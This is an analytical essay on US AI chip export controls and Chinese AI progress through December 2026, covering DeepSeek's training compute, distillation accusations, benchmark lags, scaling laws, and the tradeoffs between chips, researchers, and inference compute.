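Congress is now close to limiting the president's discretion over chips. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence authorisation bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already accepted the bills. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the generation after the H200. The H200 would remain available under the January rule.

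None of this was law on December 4, and both chambers still had to pass the final text. Negotiators had dropped another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous year's bill. It would have made chip companies serve American customers before Chinese ones, an idea that BIS later used in the H200 rule. Opponents hoped for the same result this time. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), a column by a former Republican congressman, argued that the chip provisions would harm the American industry.

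The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export control law to remote access. It would give BIS power over rentals, whereas the November rule covers only the chips. That could matter in court, because the law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable.

Support for tighter limits comes from both parties. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats, including their leader Chuck Schumer, pressed Trump on chip controls when he met Xi Jinping in September 2026. Their worry was plausible, because the administration had already suspended one export rule as part of a trade deal with China. That rule, which BIS issued in September 2025, extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by a listed organisation, which could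 otherwise buy goods that their owners could not. BIS suspended it six weeks later, and Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* gives the end of the suspension as November 9, 2026.

On the day BIS released the rule on rented chips, Trump left for Asia to meet Xi again. After their talks in Shenzhen, he said the two countries had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said AI should stay under human control. Neither statement settled which chips American companies could sell. If the defence bill passes with the AI Overwatch Act in it, Trump will not be able to offer Blackwell chips in the next round of talks, though he could still offer more H200s.

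## DeepSeek and the Chinese models trained under the controls

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, was the first widely noticed test of the chip controls. It began work in 2023, after the October 2022 controls had taken effect. In December 2024 it released V3, a general language model. On January 20, 2025 it released R1, which reasons at length before answering and matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on mathematics problems. DeepSeek let anyone download both models and published their chip counts and training hours, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not do for their own models.

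### What the $5.6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts V3's training at 2.788 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the additional hours for the reasoning model.

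| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, a first reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1, preparing examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1, training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

DeepSeek stated that the $5.576 million training cost it reported for V3 excluded earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and assumes a rental price for the hardware, not the cost of buying it. Buying 2,048 H800s at a hypothetical $30,000 each would cost about $61 million.

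Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, cite experts who put DeepSeek's true compute costs closer to half a billion dollars. Both figures could be right, because a single successful training run costs far less than all the computing a company needs to reach it, so the smaller figure is a poor guide to what a newcomer would spend to match DeepSeek.

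### How V3 compared with American models

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, two for making the prediction and four for working out how to adjust the parameter. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The same estimate provides a check on DeepSeek's account of its hardware. Divided over 2.664 million GPU-hours, it works out to 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, or about 35 percent of an H800's rated speed at 16 bits. That is an ordinary rate for a large training run, so DeepSeek did not need hidden chips to train V3 in the time it reported. The check cannot show how many other chips DeepSeek used for experiments.

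Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is the best American comparison because Meta also published its training details. It uses all 405 billion parameters on every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, and training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. V3 was trained with less than a tenth of that compute and scored higher on most tests.

DeepSeek's V3 came close to matching GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of May 2024, seven months later. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports composite benchmark scores of 94.1 for V3 and 95.5 for GPT-4o. Training V3 took about a thirtieth of the 10^26 FLOP at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4o.

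### Where the savings came from

V3 is a "mixture of experts" model. Many of its layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times the compute, though it would probably have been better.

DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. It also scheduled the work so that chips kept computing while they exchanged data, so most of the communication caused no delay. It saved enough memory to avoid splitting individual calculations across several chips, a technique that depends heavily on fast links. H800s had been legal to sell because their links were slow, and DeepSeek's engineers overcame much of that handicap.

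For R1, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The problems in mathematics had answers that a program could check, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 attempts out of 16 are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely. A common alternative is to train a second model of similar size to estimate how good each attempt is, which takes much more memory and compute.

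R1-Zero learned this way without any worked solutions to imitate. It solved 77.9 percent of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 39.2 percent for V3. The final R1 reached 79.8 percent and OpenAI's o1 79.2 percent. On a test of factual knowledge, however, R1 answered 30.1 percent of the questions correctly and o1 47.0 percent.

All the R1 work in the table took about 5 percent as many GPU-hours as V3. That was encouraging for a company short of chips, because the company could add a valuable ability to an existing model without another large pre-training run.

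### Did the controls fail, or had they barely begun?

One reading is that the controls failed because better methods made up for missing chips. DeepSeek matched strong American models with a small cluster of deliberately weakened chips, and it published its methods for other Chinese companies to use.

The other reading is that the controls had barely begun to limit DeepSeek. Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until late 2023, and chips bought that autumn still worked a year later. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. He was speaking to a Chinese outlet and had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. But nearly every AI company wants more chips, so his remark shows that the controls hurt DeepSeek but not how much.

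The choice between these readings depends partly on what the controls were for. If the aim was to keep China from ever building a model as good as GPT-4o, the controls were bound to fail, because a given level of performance takes less compute each year. If the aim was Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible", DeepSeek's methods matter less, because American developers could read the same papers and apply the methods to many more chips.

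The second reading also implies that the gap should have grown as China's H800s aged and American companies built larger clusters. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, provides some support for this. It found that the gap between downloadable and closed models was smallest around the release of R1. But by December 2026, three years after H800 sales ended, the best Chinese model was only about three months behind on one broad index. Someone who said in early 2025 that the controls just needed more time should have expected a larger gap by then.

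The performance of Chinese models was an imperfect test of the controls, because the United States allowed sales of the H20 for much of the period, approved sales of the H200 in 2026 and let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been with unrestricted access to Nvidia's best chips.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of the people named on DeepSeek's first five papers, using OpenAlex, a public database of research publications. They found affiliations for 201 of the 223 authors. Of these, 111, or 55 percent, had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions, and 49 had held an American affiliation at some point. Thirty-one of those 49 had spent just one year in the United States.

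In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, the same researchers added two papers, raising the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had been only at Chinese institutions, a slightly smaller share than before. Eighty had an American affiliation, and most of them were now in China.

The database behind the 2025 study has probably confused some DeepSeek authors with other people of the same name, so individual career histories may be unreliable. The study lists authors with current posts at a Boston children's hospital and an American health company, which are unlikely employers for people building language models. It also describes Liang as having moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and built his business in China. Such errors would tend to add foreign affiliations that the authors never had,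 so the share trained entirely in China may be higher than 55 percent.

Zegart and Johnston conclude that export controls and computing investments alone cannot meet the challenge of China's home-grown talent. The figures support a narrower point about the NSCAI's plan to draw talent away from China. Green cards for graduates of American universities could not have reached the 111 authors who never came to the United States, and would have done little to keep visitors who stayed a year. To recruit the majority, the United States would have had to persuade them to leave China.

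The study does not test whether talent mattered more to DeepSeek than chips. Good engineers got unusual results from 2,048 H800s, and they would presumably have trained a better model with 20,000. The study also covers only one company, chosen because it succeeded.

### The gap in December 2026

Most measures of the gap between Chinese and American models compare "open-weight" models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This gives a rough estimate of the national gap because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. The usual method is to count the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model matching it.

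By that method, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot, 93 days behind on December 3, 2026. Kimi scored 337 on an index that combines many benchmarks, while the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It grew by a day every day after that, so its size on any date depends a good deal on who released a model last.

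Tests of particular skills show longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, based on the institute's tests.

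| Measure | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, broad index | DeepSeek-R1 at release | 130 days |
| Raschka, broad index | Kimi K3 at release | 95 days |
| Raschka, broad index | Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | At time of writing | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | At time of writing | 8–10 months |
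| AISI, cybersecurity | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's broad index puts the average lag at three months in an October 2025 analysis and at four months for the period since January 2026. These figures do not show a steady trend.

The private tests gave a lag nearly twice as long as the public ones, which is a reason to distrust the shortest lags. A developer can train on problems that resemble a public test, deliberately or by accident, but not on questions that the testers have kept secret.

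Access to chips is also not the only thing that determines how good an open-weight model is. Amazon can buy any chip it likes, but its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Copying from American models

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer benefits from the compute used to train the stronger model without owning the chips, so distillation is a way around chip controls. It also breaches most American companies' terms of use.

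In a 2026 joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of using distillation since late 2024. The agencies call it the "critical core" of these companies' model development and say DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is misleading because it omits the cost of the data.

The agencies' evidence against the original V3 and R1 is weaker than their wording suggests. They list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train the two, but most of them, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after January 2025, so DeepSeek could have used those only for later versions. The list also omits o1, the model R1 was competing with.

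Guo and colleagues wrote that some of the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. They said DeepSeek did not deliberately include such data in the final phase of pre-training. R1-Zero's results suggest that much of R1's reasoning ability came from reinforcement learning, although its base model had already been trained on many worked mathematics problems.

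The agencies put the amount of copied text, across all six companies, at "billions of tokens". That is tiny next to the 14.8 trillion tokens of V3's pre-training but large for post-training. The set of worked examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 had about 805,000 entries averaging 5,355 tokens:

805,000 × 5,355 ≈ 4.3 billion tokens

A few billion tokens of good answers from a stronger model could therefore replace a whole post-training dataset, but not pre-training, which used most of V3's compute.

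The accusations against Moonshot are more recent. The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own architecture. A Chinese commentator, 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences, and takes this as a counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. It is a fair counterexample to that extreme claim, but it doesn't rule out that K3 itself benefited from distillation. According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, K3.1 Pro is a further post-trained version of K3, so it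 would have kept whatever K3 had learned from Claude.

Distillation probably shortens the lag, since a follower can start copying the day a better model comes out. It is much less useful for taking the lead. No public evidence shows how many months it saves.

### Rented, smuggled and Chinese-made chips

Chinese developers may also have had more compute than official sales suggest. Until November 2026 they could legally rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, and smugglers brought an unknown number into China. DeepSeek's stated hardware was enough for V3's stated training run, so neither source is needed to explain that model. K3, which has about 3 trillion parameters, is harder to check because the compute needed to train it depends on how many of them are used for each token.

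Huawei's chips cannot explain V3 or R1 either, since DeepSeek trained both on Nvidia hardware. They could have helped later models indirectly, because a company that answers its users' questions on Huawei chips can keep its Nvidia chips for training. If Kessler's estimate of at most 200,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025 was about right, these chips would have eased the shortage without ending it.

Some evidence suggests that the shortage still matters. 佘 notes that from late July 2026 until K3.1 Pro came out in October, Chinese companies released only "Flash" models, which favour speed and low cost over maximum ability. A chip shortage could explain this, but the companies may also have been following demand for cheap models.

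### How long should the lag be?

A simple calculation gives the lag that a difference in compute alone would produce. It uses "effective compute", which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that doubles its efficiency therefore gets the same benefit as one that doubles its number of chips.

Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute. To match the leader's current model, it has to increase its effective compute tenfold, which takes log2(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings. If efficiency doubles every 8 months and the rival gets no more chips, it needs

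3.32 × 8 ≈ 27 months

If its chips also double every 9 months, the two kinds of growth add up, and it needs

3.32 / (1/8 + 1/9) ≈ 14 months

The leader will have moved on by then. If both sides keep growing at these rates, the rival stays 14 months behind.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The compute ratio.** Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. That is closer to 7 to 1 than 10 to 1, and would shorten the two lags to about 23 and 12 months.
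- **Chip growth.** Nine months is the doubling time they give for new AI computing capacity worldwide. Export controls are supposed to make China's growth slower than that.
- **Efficiency growth.** Eight months is an assumed figure, and the calculation supposes that both sides improve at the same pace from the same starting point.
- **Capability.** The calculation treats effective compute as the only thing that determines how good a model is.

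The observed lags are much shorter, at about three months on the broad index and six to seven in cybersecurity. The second calculation, run in reverse, gives an effective compute ratio of only 1.6 to 1 for a three-month lag and about 3 to 1 for a lag of six to seven months. Faster progress in efficiency is not a plausible explanation on its own, because effective compute would have to double every 28 days to close a tenfold gap in 93 days.

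A more likely reason is that national totals are a poor measure of the computing power that goes into one model. Several competing developers share the American chips, and they also use them to serve a very large number of users and run experiments that never become products. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 in about 54 days on 2,048 chips, a small cluster even for China. A Chinese company that concentrates its chips on one training run can come much closer to an American rival than the national ratio suggests.

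Followers also waste less compute. Once OpenAI had shown with o1 that long reasoning worked, other companies knew the approach was worth trying before running any experiments of their own. Published research and distillation save them more compute. In the calculation, the follower's efficiency therefore improves faster than the leader's until the follower catches up, then improves more slowly because there is nobody left to copy.

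This advantage may shrink if progress comes to depend on having many users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. Serving enough people for that takes a lot of inference compute, which is where a chip shortage would hurt most.

The lag may also seem short partly because of how people measure it. Raschka counts from the day a closed model became public, but notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had a model as good as Claude Fable 5.1 three months before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro was really about six months behind in December. Moonshot's own delay offsets a little of this, because it offered K3.1 Pro through its paid service on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 12 days before it published the weights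 that Raschka counts from. The lag behind private models may matter more for security, because a company can use a model to speed up its own research long before it sells access.

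## What the strategy assumed about scaling

A government that tries to stay ahead in AI by withholding chips assumes that more training compute will keep producing better models, that chips are harder to replace than researchers, and that it can turn better models into better security. If its rules target training clusters, it also assumes that building a model matters more than running one. Officials could check very little of this in 2022, and the evidence since then is much stronger for some of these assumptions than for others.

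### More compute and better models

In October 2022, the case that capability would keep rising with compute relied mainly on GPT-3 and the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues. They had advised a developer with ten times the compute to make its model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. DeepMind researchers corrected the law in spring 2022 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), after training more than 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens to find the best use of a fixed compute budget. They found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the compute should multiply each by the square root of ten, or about 3.2.

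"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" attributes its disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which sets how far a model's parameters move at each training step. Developers lower this rate over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues lowered it on the same schedule for every model, which made training on smaller amounts of data look less effective than it was.

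The new formula for the loss has three parts:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can predict text exactly. The second term is the error from using too small a model, and the third is the error from training it on too few tokens. A developer that only enlarges the model reduces the second term but not the third.

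To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. Because it had a quarter of the parameters, it also needed much less compute to run.

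This was a success for research rather than hardware, since the better model used no more compute. But it also raised the return on future compute, provided that developers could find enough data. The usual rule of thumb from the Chinchilla work, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, is 20 tokens per parameter. A training run at the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then need

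N = √(10^26 / (6 × 20)) ≈ 0.9 trillion parameters

D = 20 × N ≈ 18 trillion tokens

A run 100 times larger would need ten times as much data, or about 180 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion.

By late 2024, unnamed employees of leading AI companies were telling reporters that much larger pre-training runs than GPT-4's had brought only modest gains. Discussing these reports in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that developers may have been running out of good text. Any shortage was probably of high-quality text, not of text overall. The web still held about 30 times as many tokens as a model like GPT-4 needed, but court documents show that Meta's staff considered a pirated library of books essential to matching the best models. If good text was running short, the scaling law could still hold, but developers could no longer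 exploit it just by buying more chips.

Later measurements support the claim that pre-training slowed down, but not that AI progress as a whole did. Bogaart and colleagues reported in July 2026 that GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, longer than any other model. But since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI.

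The index cannot show how much of the faster progress came from compute. Reasoning models were a new idea, but they also gave developers two new ways to use compute, in reinforcement learning and in producing each answer. OpenAI's chart for o1, which Ord reproduces, shows the model's score on a mathematics competition rising with both. This is good evidence that more compute still made models more capable in 2024, though by a method that nobody designing the 2022 controls could have counted on.

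The computer scientist Sara Hooker objects to using compute to measure risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her argument that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". A model trained with less compute than a threshold can still become dangerous if its user lets it reason for longer, or if its developer distilled it from a stronger model. She therefore expects fixed thresholds to fail.

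In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds as one imperfect tool among many. They want regulators to combine training compute with other measures, such as the number of users a model has or tests of what it can do. They also favour more research on effective compute.

Hooker's criticism is a serious problem for rules like the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, but much less of a problem for limits on chip sales. An official who restricts chips has to believe that a rival would do better with more of them, but does not need to know how dangerous a model becomes at 10^26 FLOP.

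A related objection is that better algorithms make chips less important each year. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, answers that developers also use better algorithms to train larger models, not just to train the same model with fewer chips. After inflation, Nvidia's flagship chip cost three times as much as its counterpart five years earlier, which would be odd if efficiency had made compute less useful. But the price reflects what companies will pay for chips and is weak evidence of their military value.

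### Chips or researchers

CSET, whose researchers had made much of the early case for controlling chips, also surveyed AI researchers about what held back their own work and published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey in detail.

The survey team drew up a list of about 31,000 people. Most had published in one of 20 leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021 while working at an American institution, and about 3,900 were industry engineers found through LinkedIn. The team received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, nearly all in the spring and summer of 2022. Of those who completed the survey, 67 percent worked in academia, 29 percent in industry and 3 percent in government.

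Ninety percent of respondents rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project of the past five years, and 52 percent said the same of "large amounts of compute". If their budget doubled, 52 percent would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. They rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

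Respondents did credit compute most for past progress. The table shows the share who strongly agreed that each factor had driven AI progress over the past decade, or would drive it over the next.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

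The question about past projects favoured talent, because every project needs skilled people but only some need large amounts of compute. The budget question is better evidence because it asked people to choose. According to *The AI innovation race*, a commentary on the survey by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, CSET also warned that researchers might overrate their own importance.

The survey's sample is a larger problem for anyone applying the results to export controls. The controls were meant to limit the few developers that train the largest models, and the survey reached hardly any people working at that scale. So few respondents had used more than 500,000 GPU-hours on a project that the team merged them with the next group down. DeepSeek used more than five times that many to train V3. Respondents who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough of it, and Gelles and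 colleagues concede that compute was constraining progress toward more general models.

The survey also closed before ChatGPT came out, so its forecast for the next decade predates the AI boom. The respondents have been only partly right. Reasoning models did come from a better algorithm, but they also needed more compute than ever.

The results are still a good argument against treating compute as a substitute for a research policy. CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI?*, the summary of a May 2023 event, describes talent as the bigger constraint for most researchers and links this to both the export controls and the plans for public computing. To explain why policymakers preferred chips anyway, the survey's lead author, Micah Musser (2023), wrote in The Hill that measures to develop talent could be "politically charged or slow to bear fruit", unlike buying chips or keeping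 others from buying them. The failure of the green card exemption in 2022 supports his explanation.

### Can one replace the other?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily a company with fewer chips could make the same progress by hiring more researchers. When σ is above 1, companies can replace one input with the other fairly easily. When σ is zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so hiring more researchers without adding compute doesn't help.

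Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used a formula that links research compute per employee, K/H, to the wage w and the price of compute r:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over these years. If companies responded by using much more compute per person, they must have been able to substitute it for researchers easily. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee.

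The alternative model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute, so falling chip prices no longer make experiments cheap. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero.

The two estimates have very different consequences for a country under chip controls. Suppose a rival has as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the research compute, and the formula weights both inputs equally. With an elasticity of 2.58, the rival's research effort is about 46 percent of the leader's, and it could catch up by employing 2.5 times as many researchers as the leader. With an elasticity of zero, if the rival runs experiments of the same size as the leader's, its research effort is 10 percent of the leader's, however many people it hires.

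Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. The data consist of 27 observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, so they assumed it was one to three for every company in every year. They warn that this assumption could make the estimate for the second model "badly wrong", because that estimate depends on how the number of large experiments changed, and the assumption holds that number constant.

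Still, it is hard to argue that America can neglect talent because it has chips. If compute can easily replace researchers, then researchers can also replace compute, and the chip controls would do less damage to China, which trains a great many researchers. If neither can replace the other, the controls do more damage, but America's own chips are also worth less without people to use them. The case for strict chip controls is therefore strongest in the circumstances where the NSCAI's immigration proposals would have helped most.

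### AI systems as researchers

This reasoning changes if AI systems can do the researchers' work. A company that uses AI systems to work on its own experiments needs chips to run those systems, so a shortage of chips also leaves it short of research labour.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments for eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test described the experiments it wanted, and a second AI system with fixed abilities wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, with at least two on each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared every model with the best human attempt.

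The main measure is a "compute multiplier", which is the chip time the best expert needs to reach a score divided by the chip time a model needs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours to match what an expert did in 40. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chip time, while an expert's cost $9,123.

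The multiplier of the best models, which reflects how quickly they reach a good result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

More thinking also seemed to help. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. The model became 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, at 53 percent more total cost, but the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes the possibility of no gain. If the effect is real, a developer can reduce the number of chips needed for experiments by using more for inference.

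Scoring on these tasks was unusually quick and accurate. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no new ideas, only standard methods and combinations or modifications of them. Schmidt and Work had wanted "the rare talent to make AI breakthroughs", and TasteVal provides no evidence that compute can replace that talent. But the human experts produced no new ideas either, so the tasks may not have required it.

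AI does less well on other tests of research ability. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human judges and 50 percent for a coin toss. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers clearly rejected papers AI agents had produced on their own. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones.

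Research could remain a mixture of human and AI work for some time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour as a possible bottleneck, alongside compute for experiments, inference and training. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go at most ten times as fast. Only better researchers, or more of them, could then speed it up further, and they would be worth far more than before. AI can therefore replace many researchers and still leave a country dependent on recruiting the best ones.

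### Training and use

BIS's 2022 export controls exempted chips with slow chip-to-chip links, which made sense if the main danger was training large models on big clusters. Reasoning models then made the compute used for each answer much more important.

Reasoning models write longer answers, and each token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter in use. For a model like DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, a short answer of 500 tokens and a long one of 20,000 cost roughly

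2 × 37 × 10^9 × 500 ≈ 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP

2 × 37 × 10^9 × 20,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP

Pre-training V3, the model behind R1, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The same compute could produce about 89 billion short answers or 2.2 billion long ones. A service giving 100 million long answers a day would use that much compute in about 22 days.

Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two uses of compute. Multiplying inference compute by ten improves a model about as much as multiplying its pre-training compute by 10^0.7, or five. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal compute on a problem could then perform like one trained with

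10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) ≈ 10^27 FLOP

Ord warns that many methods stop improving well before this point, and that extra inference helps most with problems that take people a long time or have answers that are easy to check. But OpenAI had shown that its o3 model was still improving with 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model used.

Using more compute for inference weakens some chip controls. A threshold on training compute doesn't cover a model that took modest compute to train but uses a lot when it runs. Inference also needs fewer fast connections between chips, so a developer can use small data centres and chips that are poorly suited to training, such as the H20.

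But the shift makes the total number of chips more important. When nearly all the compute went into pre-training, a country that copied or downloaded a finished model got most of its value while using very little compute of its own. A reasoning model needs a lot of compute each time it is used. Ord points out that stealing such a model's weights becomes less useful, since the thief still needs the chips to run it. If each task takes 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks at once.

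CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) makes a similar case for American compute after DeepSeek. The think tank cites work by Heim and Ashley Lin of the research organisation RAND to argue that the country with the most compute can train the best models, run them at scale and carry out more experiments. It expected the gap between American and Chinese AI to widen if technical trends continued and the controls increasingly hindered China. China's lag of about three months on a broad index in December 2026 gives that forecast little support so far, though such indexes measure how well models answer questions and don't capture how widely a country can run them.

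A state with few chips can still devote a great deal of compute to a handful of military problems, such as finding a flaw in a weapons system, but it would struggle to give every analyst, engineer and factory manager a reasoning model. Chip controls are therefore better at limiting how widely a country uses AI than at keeping it from ever using a very capable system.

Developers may also use inference compute to improve training. In 2017 DeepMind had AlphaGo Zero play 25,000 games of Go against itself, searching through thousands of possible moves, and then trained it to predict the search's choices without searching. It repeated this process many times. Ord thinks language model developers could similarly train each new model on the previous model's best long answers. A shortage of chips for inference would then slow training as well, and the distinction BIS drew in 2022 would matter even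 less.

### From better models to better security

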